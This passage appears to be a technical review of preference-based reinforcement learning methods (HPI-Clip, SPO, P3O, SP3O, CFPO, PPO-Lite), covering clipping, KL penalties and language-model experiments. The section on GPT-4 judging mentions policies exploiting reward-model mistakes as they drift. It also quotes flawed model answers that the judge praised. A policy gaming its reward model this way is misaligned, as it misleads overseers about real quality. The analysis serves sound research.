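The two policies in a contest never meet. Each runs alone, and the margin compares moments from one run with moments from the other. Let $x^\pi(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of steps on which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The average margin of $\pi$ over $\pi'$ is

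$$\bar M(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim x^{\pi},\;z'\sim x^{\pi'}}\big[M(z,z')\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are independent random moments, each a state with its action, from the runs of $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The policy $\pi$ is optimal if $\bar M(\pi,\pi')\ge0$ for every $\pi'$. The three robots form a contest with one state and three actions.

The theory covers finite sets of states and actions and requires the environment to be *unichain*. This means that for each fixed rule for choosing actions, there is one group of states that the system eventually enters and keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. An environment where a robot can fall into either of two pits and never climb out violates this condition. Adding a small chance at every step of returning to the start restores it.

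Under these conditions, some *stationary* policy is optimal. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, but it does as well here as policies that remember the whole past (provided their long-run frequencies exist). The reason is that the average margin depends only on those frequencies. Given the frequencies $x$ of any policy, the stationary policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}$$

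has the same ones. With the robots, choosing A, B and C in strict rotation produces the same frequencies as choosing at random. An ordinary Markov decision process of this kind always has an optimal policy without randomness, whereas a contest may not.

Linear programming can also find an optimal policy exactly in polynomial time. The program has $|S||A|+|S|+1$ variables, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so a problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 501 variables. The textbook method for such games would list all of the roughly $10^{60}$ deterministic policies. But the linear program requires the transition probabilities and the margin for all 79,800 pairs of different state-action combinations, so it suits only small problems.

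### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). It starts by scoring each state and action against the policy's own behaviour:

$$c^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}x^\pi(s',a')\,M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big).$$

A positive score means that a moment is preferable to a typical moment under the policy. The scores average to zero over the policy's own behaviour because each margin appears once as a positive and once as a negative.

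An action also affects later states, so HPI adds up the scores that follow. $Q_M^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected sum of all scores after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from there, and $V_M^\pi(s)$ is the same sum averaged over the policy's actions in $s$. There is no discounting. The sums stay finite if the environment is also *aperiodic*, which rules out policies that visit states in a fixed rhythm forever. The *marginal advantage* is then

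$$A_M^\pi(s,a)=Q_M^\pi(s,a)-V_M^\pi(s),$$

and it gives the margin between any two policies:

$$\bar M(\pi,\pi')=\sum_{s,a}x^{\pi}(s,a)\,A_M^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

A new policy that favours actions with positive marginal advantage therefore beats the old one. HPI finds one by updating every state's action probabilities with the rule

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_M^{\pi_k}(s,a)},$$

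where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

One of the paper's robot tasks uses a rock-paper-scissors rule. Walking tall beats walking fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats tall, each with a margin of 1. The table shows one step with $\eta=1$ in a simplified version with a single state and three actions, where the marginal advantage equals the score.

| Action | Share before | Score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
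| Tall | 50% | $0.3-0.2=+0.1$ | 54% |
| Fast | 30% | $0.2-0.5=-0.3$ | 22% |
| Stable | 20% | $0.5-0.3=+0.2$ | 24% |

The new policy beats the old one by 0.04 on average, but it is further from the optimum, which chooses each of the three behaviors a third of the time. The *optimality gap* is the margin by which the best opponent beats a policy. Here the best opponent always walks stably, and the gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.32. Later updates will make stable walking common, which raises the score of fast walking. The policy therefore keeps circling the optimum without converging.

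For this reason HPI returns an average of all its policies. It averages the frequencies $x$, not the action probabilities. If one policy spends 90 per cent of its time in a state and always turns left there, while another spends 10 per cent of its time there and always turns right, the average policy turns left in that state 90 per cent of the time.

After $K$ rounds, the optimality gap of this average is at most

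$$4M_{\max}\,\tau\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|}{K}},$$

where $M_{\max}$ is the largest margin and $\tau$ is a constant that tends to be larger when policies take longer to settle into their long-run frequencies. The guarantee requires a unichain, aperiodic environment, at least $\ln|A|$ rounds and a learning rate of $\sqrt{\ln|A|/K}/(2M_{\max}\tau)$. In the walking example $\tau$ is 1, so a guaranteed gap of 0.1 takes 1,758 rounds, and a gap of 0.05 takes four times as many. The learning rate for 1,758 rounds is about 0.0125, far below the 1 in the table.

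### The clipped version

A neural network can't update each state separately, so Colaço Carr and colleagues rewrite the update as an objective. With $\rho=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_k(a\mid s)$, it is

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{s,a}x^{\pi_k}(s,a)\,\rho\Big(A_M^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\frac1\eta\log\rho\Big).$$

The logarithm adds up to a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Using $A_M$ here instead of $Q_M$ changes nothing, since the two differ by an amount that depends only on the state. HPI-Clip removes the penalty and uses PPO's clip in its place:

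$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{s,a}x^{\pi_k}(s,a)\,\min\Big(\rho\,A_M^{\pi_k}(s,a),\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_M^{\pi_k}(s,a)\Big).$$

In practice, the policy collects a batch of steps, and the algorithm scores each step by averaging its margins against a sample of stored behaviour. A value function and generalised advantage estimation turn these scores into advantages, as they do with rewards in PPO.

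The two updates can differ noticeably. In the walking example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the clipped objective rewards increasing tall walking up to 60 per cent and stable walking up to 24 per cent. The three shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a policy that reaches both limits walks fast at most 16 per cent of the time. This gives fast walking a ratio of at most 0.53, which is below the clip's lower limit of 0.8.

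PPO is the special case in which the margin is a difference of rewards. If $M((s,a),(s',a'))=r(s,a)-r(s',a')$, the score becomes

$$c^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)-\bar r^\pi,$$

where $\bar r^\pi$ is the policy's average reward per step. Both $Q_M$ and $V_M$ then subtract $\bar r^\pi$ at every step, so it cancels from their difference. The marginal advantage equals the ordinary advantage, and the objective is the PPO clip.

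This cancellation can fail when a run may end early. If staying upright earns 1 point per step and the policy's average is also 1, each upright step scores 0. An implementation that counts nothing after a fall then gives the robot no reason to avoid falling. Colaço Carr and colleagues may have had the same problem on easy tasks such as balancing a pendulum. Performance collapsed once the earlier policies were nearly optimal, and they attribute this to new policies rarely beating the old ones. They solved it by comparing each step with 100 extra samples from the first policy.

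At the start of a round, SP3O's update has much the same form, since it raises a segment's probability in proportion to its average return difference against other segments from the same policy. SP3O would still run on cyclic votes, although the theorems of Assmus and colleagues assume a reward function. P3O as Wu and colleagues ran it could not represent cyclic preferences, because its reward model gives every answer a single score.

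### What the guarantee leaves out

The $1/\sqrt K$ rate also holds for the objective with the KL penalty, if each round solves that objective exactly. The rate does not account for clipping or for the errors of a neural network. It also applies to the average policy, which HPI-Clip can only approximate by *behaviour cloning*, training the final network to imitate about 490 stored trajectories from earlier rounds. Colaço Carr and colleagues did this in their two tasks with cyclic preferences. In the other eleven they kept the last policy, which is less of a concern because a reward function defines the goal in those tasks, so there is no cycle for the policy to follow.

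The value function is also harder to learn than in PPO. A step's score depends on what the policy usually does, so the same step can score well in one round and badly in a later one. P3O and SP3O avoid this difficulty because they have no value function.

The number of margins is the biggest practical obstacle. Each update in the robot experiments used 2,048 steps, and comparing each step with a queue of 100 stored steps takes 204,800 margins. A full run of a million steps takes about 100 million. With the queue of 10 used for the cyclic tasks, a run of that length would still take 10 million, close to the 11 million verdicts that SP3O used in its main robot tests. People can't supply that many, so the margins have to come from a formula or a learned preference model. Unlike a reward model, a preference model takes both items as input and can represent cyclic preferences, but it can still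 generalise wrongly to new behaviour.

The scale of the margins also matters. The earlier gamble between +2 and −10 is worse than the safe action by 1 point on average. But if the margin is the Bradley–Terry preference probability minus one half, the gamble's average margin is +0.16, and the optimal policy under that margin always gambles. For evaluators who follow Bradley–Terry, Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore recommend fitting $M$ so that $\mathrm{logistic}(M)$ matches the observed choices. Under ideal conditions, the fitted margin equals the difference in reward.

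### SPO and whole trajectories

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO, or SPPO in the HPI-Clip paper), by Swamy and colleagues, also aims for the minimax winner but compares whole trajectories. It compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones and scores it by its average result. SPO then divides this score equally among the trajectory's steps and uses the shares as rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

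Earlier methods for such games trained two policies against each other, which can be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. Swapping the players only flips the sign of the margin, so two policies that start out identical would make identical updates. Their guarantee, like HPI's, applies to the average of the policies. After $T$ rounds the optimality gap is at most $8H\sqrt{\ln|A|/T}$, where $H$ is the horizon, and the policy may need the history of the whole run as input. In their practical version, they keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

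Splitting the score equally doesn't change which policies are best, because the shares add up to the original score, but it does make learning harder. Suppose a run consists of two tall steps, a stable step and a fast one, with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 from the table. HPI-Clip gives the fast step −0.3. Colaço Carr and colleagues' implementation of SPO averages over the run, which gives every step 0.025 and makes the fast step look slightly good. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a value function may struggle with such shares, since they depend on parts of the run that the current state doesn't reveal. Even so, the equal split sped up learning in their tests, presumably because the alternative was a single score for the entire run. Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the effect directly by varying the number of steps in the average.

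Comparisons of whole trajectories can express preferences that HPI-Clip's margin can't. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible while staying within a limit on the reward from the last quarter of the run. A margin that compares single moments could capture that goal only if the state recorded the time and the reward earned so far in that quarter.

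## Whether clipping makes preference training stable

Researchers use "stable" to mean several things about a training method. A method has *invariance* if an irrelevant shift in the rewards leaves its updates unchanged. It has *restraint* if the policy moves only a little, in one round or over all of training. It has *reliability* if training doesn't collapse and repeated runs end with similar results. One property does not guarantee another. For example, a very low learning rate makes any method restrained, but a shifted reward can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

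Wu and colleagues prove invariance for P3O without using the clip. Their evidence for calling joint clipping more stable than separate clipping is about restraint, because they compare how much reward each version earns for a given drift from the base model. They also expect P3O to be more stable than PPO because it has no value function. That is partly a claim about reliability, but they don't report repeated runs. Assmus and colleagues added the clip to SP3O for stability, which they don't define, and tested it by its effect on the return.

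Liu proves that, with clipping, adding the same constant to every advantage in a state generally changes the best policy. P3O avoids this problem because it subtracts one response's reward from the other's before clipping.

SP3O lacks this protection because its two segments may start in different states. Suppose every segment from one starting state wins its comparisons by a wide margin, whatever the policy does there. Without clipping, the starting state's effect on the gradient averages out. But clipping removes the gradient for good actions once they reach their limit, while worse actions are still made more likely.

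### Clip, KL penalty or neither

Assmus and colleagues compared three versions of SP3O on simulated robots with a horizon of 1,000. One used the clip, one had no limit on the probability ratios, and one replaced the clip with a KL penalty:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}D_n\prod_{k=1}^{L}\rho_{n,k}\,q_{n,k}.$$

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the clipped version outperformed both alternatives. On Swimmer, all three were comparable given the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which the paper shows only as shaded bands. Assmus and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used for this test.

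The clip may rarely have taken effect on Swimmer. The policy draws each action from a normal distribution around the network's output, and a wider distribution makes the probability ratio less sensitive to a change in that output. The initial standard deviation was 1 on Swimmer, 0.30 on Ant and 0.27 on HalfCheetah. Swimmer also has only two motors, compared with Ant's eight and HalfCheetah's six. If an early update shifts the average command to every motor by 0.02, about 28 per cent of Ant's ratios leave the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but almost none of Swimmer's do.

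The test is stronger evidence for limiting updates in some way than for choosing the clip over a KL penalty. Assmus and colleagues don't give the penalty's weight $\beta$ or say whether they tuned it. A weight that is too small barely restricts the updates, and one that is too large slows learning. In the original PPO tests, the two methods had close scores, with 0.82 for the best clip range and 0.74 for the best KL penalty.

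The test also shows little about reliability. Assmus and colleagues smoothed the learning curves over a window of 50 updates. If these runs lasted 100 updates, like those in the main experiments, that window covers half the training, and a brief collapse in a few runs would hardly show in the curves.

They used the same smoothing and horizon to test whether the second policy in SP3O's loss should be the previous policy or the sampling policy. The choice mattered only on Ant, where the previous policy did better, so their main text overstates the result by presenting it as general support for the previous policy. Using the sampling policy leaves one product of ratios instead of two, but it did no better on any robot, so the extra product does not seem to be a major problem.

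### Other limits on SP3O's updates

The clip was one of several devices that steadied SP3O in the robot experiments:

- The algorithm scaled down any gradient with a norm above 0.5.
- It rescaled the return differences to a standard deviation of 1 at each training step.
- It made only five passes over each batch before collecting new data.
- It used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.0003.

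The gradient limit can't replace the clip, because it shortens an update without changing its direction. Suppose 99 pairs each contribute a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, and a single pair with an extreme product of ratios contributes 1,000 at right angles to them. The limit scales the update to length 0.5, but the update still points almost entirely in the single pair's direction. If that pair's first segment is the better one and its second segment is unchanged, the clip can cut the pair's weight to at most 38 for a 20-step segment.

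The clip can't replace the gradient limit either. If the first segment is the worse one and has become 1,000 times as likely, the minimum in the loss selects the unclipped term. The gradient then correctly pushes the segment's probability down, but with a weight of 1,000.

The comparison with the unclipped version therefore measures what clipping adds to training that already has other limits. Assmus and colleagues did not remove those limits one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes. The unclipped version might also have done better with fewer passes or a lower learning rate. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* cites a 2020 study by Engstrom and others as evidence that implementation details matter more to PPO than clipping does.

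In the language-model experiments, Assmus and colleagues limited the gradient norm to 1 and trained only small added matrices, leaving the model's original weights fixed. They ran SP3O with a clip and with a KL penalty and don't claim an advantage for either. They also compared two denominators for the ratios. For every algorithm, using the base model gave a better trade-off between toxicity and drift than using the current sampling policy. In that test, it helped to restrain the policy relative to the base model, which PPO's usual clip does not do.

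### P3O with and without the clip

Wu and colleagues tested the clip more directly on a question-answering task. They compared P3O's joint form with the unclipped pairwise gradient at learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $1\times10^{-5}$. Clipping gave more reward for the same drift, particularly early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. It helped more at the higher learning rates.

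This pattern is expected because a small step keeps the ratios near 1, where the clip has no effect. The clip is partly a way to allow larger steps, so a developer who already uses a low learning rate has less to gain from it.

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty towards the base model from 0.02 to 0.2. A larger weight slightly improved the trade-off between reward and drift but lowered the final reward, so they favour a small weight.

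On a summarisation task, separate clipping reached a slightly higher reward than joint clipping but had a worse trade-off between reward and drift. This may only reflect the joint clip's tighter limit at the same $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues give no seeds or confidence intervals for any of these tests, so the small differences are only suggestive.

### How often the clip acts

In 2024, *Back to Basics* reported that clipping was rare in preference training. Later experiments show that this depends on how much training is done on each batch. With one step per batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* describes setups that use each answer only once but still clip, because they split the batch into smaller parts and take a step on each. In that paper's preference-training runs, the clipped share rose during training.

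Reusing each batch many times can make training collapse despite the clip. The paper's experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with three answers per problem and no KL penalty. Training collapsed at eight passes over each batch for the two smaller models and at sixteen for the largest. Taking up to eight steps on separate parts of a fresh batch did not cause collapse by itself, but combining such steps with four passes over the batch could.

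These runs used right-or-wrong rewards and one ratio per token, so the threshold of eight passes doesn't transfer to SP3O. The general problem still applies, because each extra pass can move the policy further from the one that produced the data.

### A penalty in place of the clip

The paper's alternative, CFPO, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

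It takes this formula from Simple Policy Optimization, an earlier method for simulated environments that is unrelated to the SPO of Swamy and colleagues. The penalty comes from a limit on total variation, a distance between two distributions that averages how far the ratio is from 1. For a single sample, the objective is highest when the ratio is $1+\varepsilon$ for a good action and $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one. The table compares the gradients with respect to the ratio for an advantage of +1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$.

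| Ratio | PPO's clip | CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

CFPO slows the policy before it reaches the limit and pulls it back afterwards, whereas the clip does neither. In the mathematics runs, CFPO never collapsed on the 3-billion-parameter model, but it collapsed at sixteen passes on the other two. On the largest model, GRPO collapsed no earlier than CFPO. CFPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy on one mathematics benchmark, but CFPO did worse on another, GSM8K, with the smallest and largest models. Each of the 80 training runs appears to use a different setting, so they don't measure variation between seeds.

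The preference-training test is closer to P3O. It used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, a reward model and two answers per prompt. With two answers, RLOO uses the same reward differences as P3O, but the clip and the penalty apply to token ratios. The table gives the results with and without the usual KL penalty towards the base model.

| Measure | Base model | Clip | Clip, no KL | CFPO | CFPO, no KL |
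|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, % | 3.5 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| The same, adjusted for length, % | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| Average of six general tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.572 |

The clipped version's answers grew longer as its reward rose, and its advantage over CFPO disappeared once the evaluation adjusted for length. CFPO also preserved more of the base model's abilities, even without a KL penalty.

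This is promising evidence for restraint, but it doesn't show that the shape of the penalty is the cause. At a ratio of 1.1, CFPO's gradient is half of PPO's, so it takes smaller steps at the same learning rate. The experiment used untuned default settings for both methods. A comparison at equal drift, or with a lower learning rate for the clipped version, would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of step size.

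HPI-Clip could adopt this penalty directly because it has one ratio per action. P3O could apply it to each answer's ratio. SP3O would have to penalise either every step or the product for the whole segment, and the second penalty could be enormous for long segments.

### When comparisons disagree

Liu identifies a case where the ordinary clip does pull the policy back. If the same action sometimes has a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one, the average clipped objective decreases as the probability ratio moves outside the clipping range in either direction. Its maximum is at $1+\varepsilon$ when the average advantage is positive and at $1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative.

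Pairwise comparisons often produce such disagreement. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2, so A beats B by 1 and loses to C by 1. With an exact value function, PPO gives A an advantage of +0.1 every time, and the objective is flat once A's ratio exceeds 1.2. Under P3O's separate clip, with the other answers' ratios at 1, A's comparisons with B contribute no gradient above 1.2, but its comparisons with C still do. The average slope there is therefore −0.2, and A's ratio moves back towards 1.2.

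The noise in P3O's sampled baseline thus makes the clip restrain middling answers more strongly, but not the best and worst ones. C never loses a comparison and B never wins one, so nothing lowers C's ratio once it rises above 1.2 or raises B's once it falls below 0.8.

In SP3O, each segment appears in about nine pairs, so a middling segment can win and lose within the same batch. P3O draws only one pair per prompt, so this effect must come from similar answers to other prompts or from later batches. Liu's result also treats each ratio separately. But probabilities must sum to 1, which can force a ratio out of the clipping range, as happens with fast walking in the HPI-Clip example.

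### What the clip adds to a KL penalty

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effect of clipping from that of a KL penalty. It treats a whole answer as one action, as P3O does, and assumes numerical rewards.

Huang and colleagues first describe how training can stall even with exact gradients. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a good answer has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 0.75, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.05. If the policy's parameters are three logits, a small gradient step raises the average reward but lowers the probability of the best answer. The good answer is more common, so its logit increases more.

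They construct a problem in which this effect makes the best answer exponentially rare before training recovers, even though the base model gives that answer at least one time in six. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. P3O's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient on average, so with exact gradients and one step per batch, P3O would follow the same path. The clip would not help, because it has no effect on the first step on each batch.

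To fix this, they measure the KL penalty from the most recent policy and reset that reference every round. The penalty can then be strong without permanently keeping the policy close to the base model. For policies that adjust weights on fixed features, they prove that this is enough to learn efficiently without a clip.

PPO-Lite adds the clip and covers more general policies. It reaches an average reward within $\Delta$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of samples of order

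$$\frac{C\,R^3\big(\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\Delta^3},$$

ignoring further logarithms. Here $R$ bounds the size of the rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. $C$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the base model's probability of giving a best answer. Halving $\Delta$ takes about eight times as many samples.

In this analysis, the KL penalty determines how far each round should move the policy. The clip reduces how much a few samples with large ratios can distort the estimate, so the necessary batch size depends on the chosen limits rather than on the largest ratio. Huang and colleagues assume that each round finds a nearly optimal policy for the clipped objective, but don't show that the clip makes this easier. They note that the corners at the clipping limits may make it harder.

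The theorem allows the ratio for a whole answer to range from $e^{-2}$ to $e^{2}$, or 0.14 to 7.4, which is much wider than PPO's range. An upper limit of 1.2 would require a KL penalty about eleven times as strong. With $C=5$, $R=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the number of rounds in the guarantee would then rise from 24 to 253. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the clip and the penalty together.

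The benefit carries over only partly to paired objectives. In P3O's separate form, each answer's update includes the other answer's ratio, which the clip does not limit. If the second answer has become five times as likely, the first answer's update becomes five times as large. SP3O clips both segments' ratios, but the product of many clipped ratios can still be very large. SP3O's theory must also cover random transitions, which the PPO-Lite theorem does not.

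The advice to reset the reference seems to conflict with the language-model test in which Assmus and colleagues did better by keeping the base model as the reference, because the two results measure success differently. Huang and colleagues count the samples and steps needed to approach the highest reward, while Assmus and colleagues' toxicity test also penalizes drift from the base model.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a paired method that needs neither a clip nor probability ratios as weights. Rebel-OnPolicy, a variant of an earlier algorithm called Rebel, draws two answers from the sampling policy and minimises

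$$\Big(\frac1\eta\,(g-g_{\text{old}})-\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is the log gap between the answers' probabilities, as in P3O's joint form, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. With $\eta=0.1$, a reward difference of 1 calls for a change of 0.1 in the log gap, and a difference of 3 calls for 0.3. P3O's joint clip with $\varepsilon=0.2$ would stop rewarding movement at 0.2 for both pairs. Rebel-OnPolicy has a guarantee of the same general kind as PPO-Lite's, for policies with fixed features. It depends on accurate reward differences, however, and verdicts recorded only as +1 or −1 would set the same target for a narrow win as for a decisive one.

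## Results on language models

Wu and colleagues presented P3O at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and published it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024 with a new subtitle, *Language Model Alignment with Comparative RL*. The 2023 version compared P3O with PPO and online DPO on two tasks.

### The 2023 tests of P3O

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy started as a model with 6 billion parameters that had already learned from example summaries. The second task was to answer questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For this task, Wu and colleagues trained policies with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs on both tasks.

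They tried five learning rates for PPO, chose the one with the best trade-off between reward and drift, and used it for P3O and online DPO without further tuning. This makes P3O's lead over PPO more convincing. Online DPO might have done better if its learning rate had also been tuned.

### Reward against drift

The highest reward is a poor measure of success by itself, because a reward model makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit when it drifts far from the base model. Wu and colleagues therefore tested each policy after every 500 updates and plotted its average reward against its KL divergence from the base model. The points from one training run form a curve that starts at the base model, where the divergence is zero. An algorithm whose curve lies above another's gets more reward for the same divergence. Longer training moves a policy along its curve, so an algorithm does not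 look better merely because it has taken more steps.

On summaries, P3O with the joint clip had the best curve of the three algorithms. Online DPO learned faster, but at the same reward it had drifted 25 per cent further than P3O. On questions, P3O's curves were 0.1 to 0.3 points of reward above those of the other two algorithms for both model sizes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.1 wins 52.5 per cent of comparisons and one that leads by 0.3 wins 57 per cent, so "modest" might describe this lead better than "substantial", the word Wu and colleagues use.

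The curves for questions also compare the separately clipped version of P3O with PPO, but the jointly clipped version with online DPO. Each point is an average over 280 test prompts (200 for summaries).

### GPT-4 as the judge

Wu and colleagues then compared how the highest-reward checkpoint from each algorithm answered the Anthropic questions, using the joint clip for P3O. They judged the answers with the reward model and with GPT-4, a much larger language model from OpenAI, which received two answers in random order and picked the more helpful one.

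| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL divergence per answer | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Tokens per answer | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

P3O won 57.0 per cent of comparisons against PPO and 69.3 per cent against the base model with GPT-4 as the judge. Online DPO won 49.5 per cent of comparisons against P3O when the reward model was the judge, but 45.4 per cent when GPT-4 was.

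Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average rewards in the table imply that P3O would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with PPO and 71 per cent with the base model, close to the rates in GPT-4's judgements. The same calculation predicts an even split between P3O and online DPO. GPT-4's judgements therefore roughly matched the reward model's predictions except for online DPO, the policy that had drifted furthest, as expected if online DPO had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

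However, the evidence for that exception is weak. If GPT-4 judged one pair for each of 280 prompts, 45.4 per cent would be 1.5 standard errors below an even split. The result against PPO would be 2.3 standard errors above it, and the result against the base model would be more than six standard errors above it.

About half of online DPO's extra drift comes from its longer answers, because an answer's KL divergence is summed over its tokens. Online DPO's answers were 10 per cent longer than P3O's and drifted about 11 per cent more per token, which together make the 22 per cent difference in the table. PPO drifted least, so its 57–43 loss to P3O does not compare the two at equal drift. Dividing each policy's gain in reward by the square root of its drift roughly adjusts for this, since a 2023 study by Gao and others found that true reward depends on the square root of drift. This gives 0.28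 for P3O, 0.26 for online DPO and 0.22 for PPO, the same order as in GPT-4's judgments.

GPT-4's verdicts have their own weakness. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but they did not ask people to judge these answers. In three examples that they print to illustrate P3O's strengths, GPT-4 rewarded answers that sounded informative and missed plain errors:

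- A user wanted to move to a mid-sized city. P3O's policy suggested Austin, Dallas or Phoenix, and GPT-4 accepted these as possible matches, though Dallas and Phoenix are among the largest cities in the United States.
- Another user asked how to make soap. The policy named "oil or lye" as the usual ingredients, when soap needs both, and recommended freezing the ingredients and using deodorants. GPT-4 praised the detail.
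- A third user wanted help with understanding bitcoin. The policy claimed that people can spend it anywhere they want. GPT-4 preferred this to the other policies' replies, which were all questions such as "What is Bitcoin?"

P3O's answers were the shortest, so a preference for long answers can't explain its wins. But GPT-4 was asked to judge only helpfulness, so the win rates don't measure harmlessness, even though the dataset is named for both.

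The examples also show how weak the base model was. Its reply about soap was close to gibberish, and much of the improvement may have been in basic coherence. Comparing algorithms on the same weak model is still fair, but the size of the gains probably doesn't carry over to a model that already writes well, where subtler errors in the reward model matter more.

### SP3O on toxic text

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O, P3O and online DPO on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters that continues whatever text it receives. They used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to provoke insults and obscenities. They aimed to make the continuations less toxic while keeping the model close to its original version. All three algorithms trained only a small adapter, a set of added matrices of rank 16.

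At each training step, the current policy generated two continuations, of up to 64 tokens, for each of eight prompts. Scores from Detoxify, an automatic classifier, decided every comparison. P3O and online DPO compared the two continuations for each prompt, which made at most eight pairs. SP3O used sentences as segments. It split all sixteen continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so Detoxify scored about the same amount of text as for the other algorithms.

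Assmus and colleagues ran each algorithm for 2,000 training steps with five seeds. Every 50 steps, they measured average toxicity on a difficult set of held-out prompts and KL divergence on 1,000 prompts from the whole collection. Both versions of SP3O, one with a clip and one with a KL penalty, reached lower toxicity than online DPO at the same KL divergence. SP3O and P3O had very similar results.

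The P3O result partly supports the findings of Wu and colleagues. A different team, working on a different task and choosing learning rates separately for P3O and online DPO, also found that P3O had the better trade-off. However, this team used the separately clipped version of P3O without a reward model, and did not include PPO in the comparison.

Assmus and colleagues then repeated the training with continuations of 128 and 256 tokens. As the continuations grew longer, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while P3O and online DPO reduced it more slowly. The curves of toxicity against drift stayed similar for all the algorithms, so the length of the continuations had little effect on how far a policy had to drift to reach a given level of toxicity.

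The number of comparisons probably explains much of this. If sentences average 16 tokens, SP3O gets 32 pairs per step from 64-token continuations and 128 from 256-token ones, before it discards near-ties. P3O and online DPO get eight pairs at either length, and each comparison covers four times as much text at 256 tokens.

SP3O gains speed at 256 tokens, but each step generates and judges four times as much text as a step at 64. It would need less text overall only if it reached the same toxicity in under a quarter of the steps. The extra text per step does not affect its advantage over P3O at the same length, since both process about the same number of tokens.

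All of the tests used 64-token continuations, regardless of training length. This may have put P3O and online DPO at a disadvantage. When they were trained on 256 tokens, three quarters of the text used for each judgment fell outside the length tested. SP3O used separate judgments of the early sentences, so it got direct feedback on the text that was tested. Also testing each policy at its training length would show how much of the slowdown came from this mismatch.

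### How the toxicity run departs from SP3O's theory

SP3O's theory covers random transitions, but adding a token to a text is a deterministic transition. The run also changed the algorithm in several ways, so its success is better evidence for comparing sentences in general than for the segment theorem.

One change reduced every preference to +1 or −1, however much Detoxify's scores differed. This trains a policy to win comparisons more often, which is slightly different from lowering the average toxicity that the test measured.

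The theory requires $D$ to have a size, and keeping only its sign did more harm in this run because sentences were paired at random across prompts. Suppose a provocative prompt produces sentences that score 0.7 or 0.9 for toxicity, while sentences from other prompts score 0.1. Both the 0.7 and the 0.9 sentence lose to those other sentences and receive −1, so these comparisons give SP3O no information about which of the two is better. Differences of −0.6 and −0.8 would have distinguished them. P3O compares continuations of the same prompt, so the milder one would usually win.

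A third change was to average log-probabilities over the length of each text instead of multiplying the ratios of all the steps, as the theory does. This keeps the weights moderate, but the gradient is no longer the one in the theorem. Each token's contribution to the update is divided by the length of its text, so a token in a 5-token text gets four times the weight of a token in a 20-token text.

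Averaging also weakened a limit built into online DPO, which gives a pair less weight as the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected texts grows. If the preferred of two 64-token continuations has an average log-ratio to the base model that is 0.2 per token higher, summing over all tokens with the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Assmus and colleagues used would reduce DPO's weight on the pair from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.002, leaving out the constant factor $\beta$. Averaging would reduce it only to 0.475. Online DPO therefore kept widening the gap almost as strongly as at the start of training, which may account for some of its extra drift.

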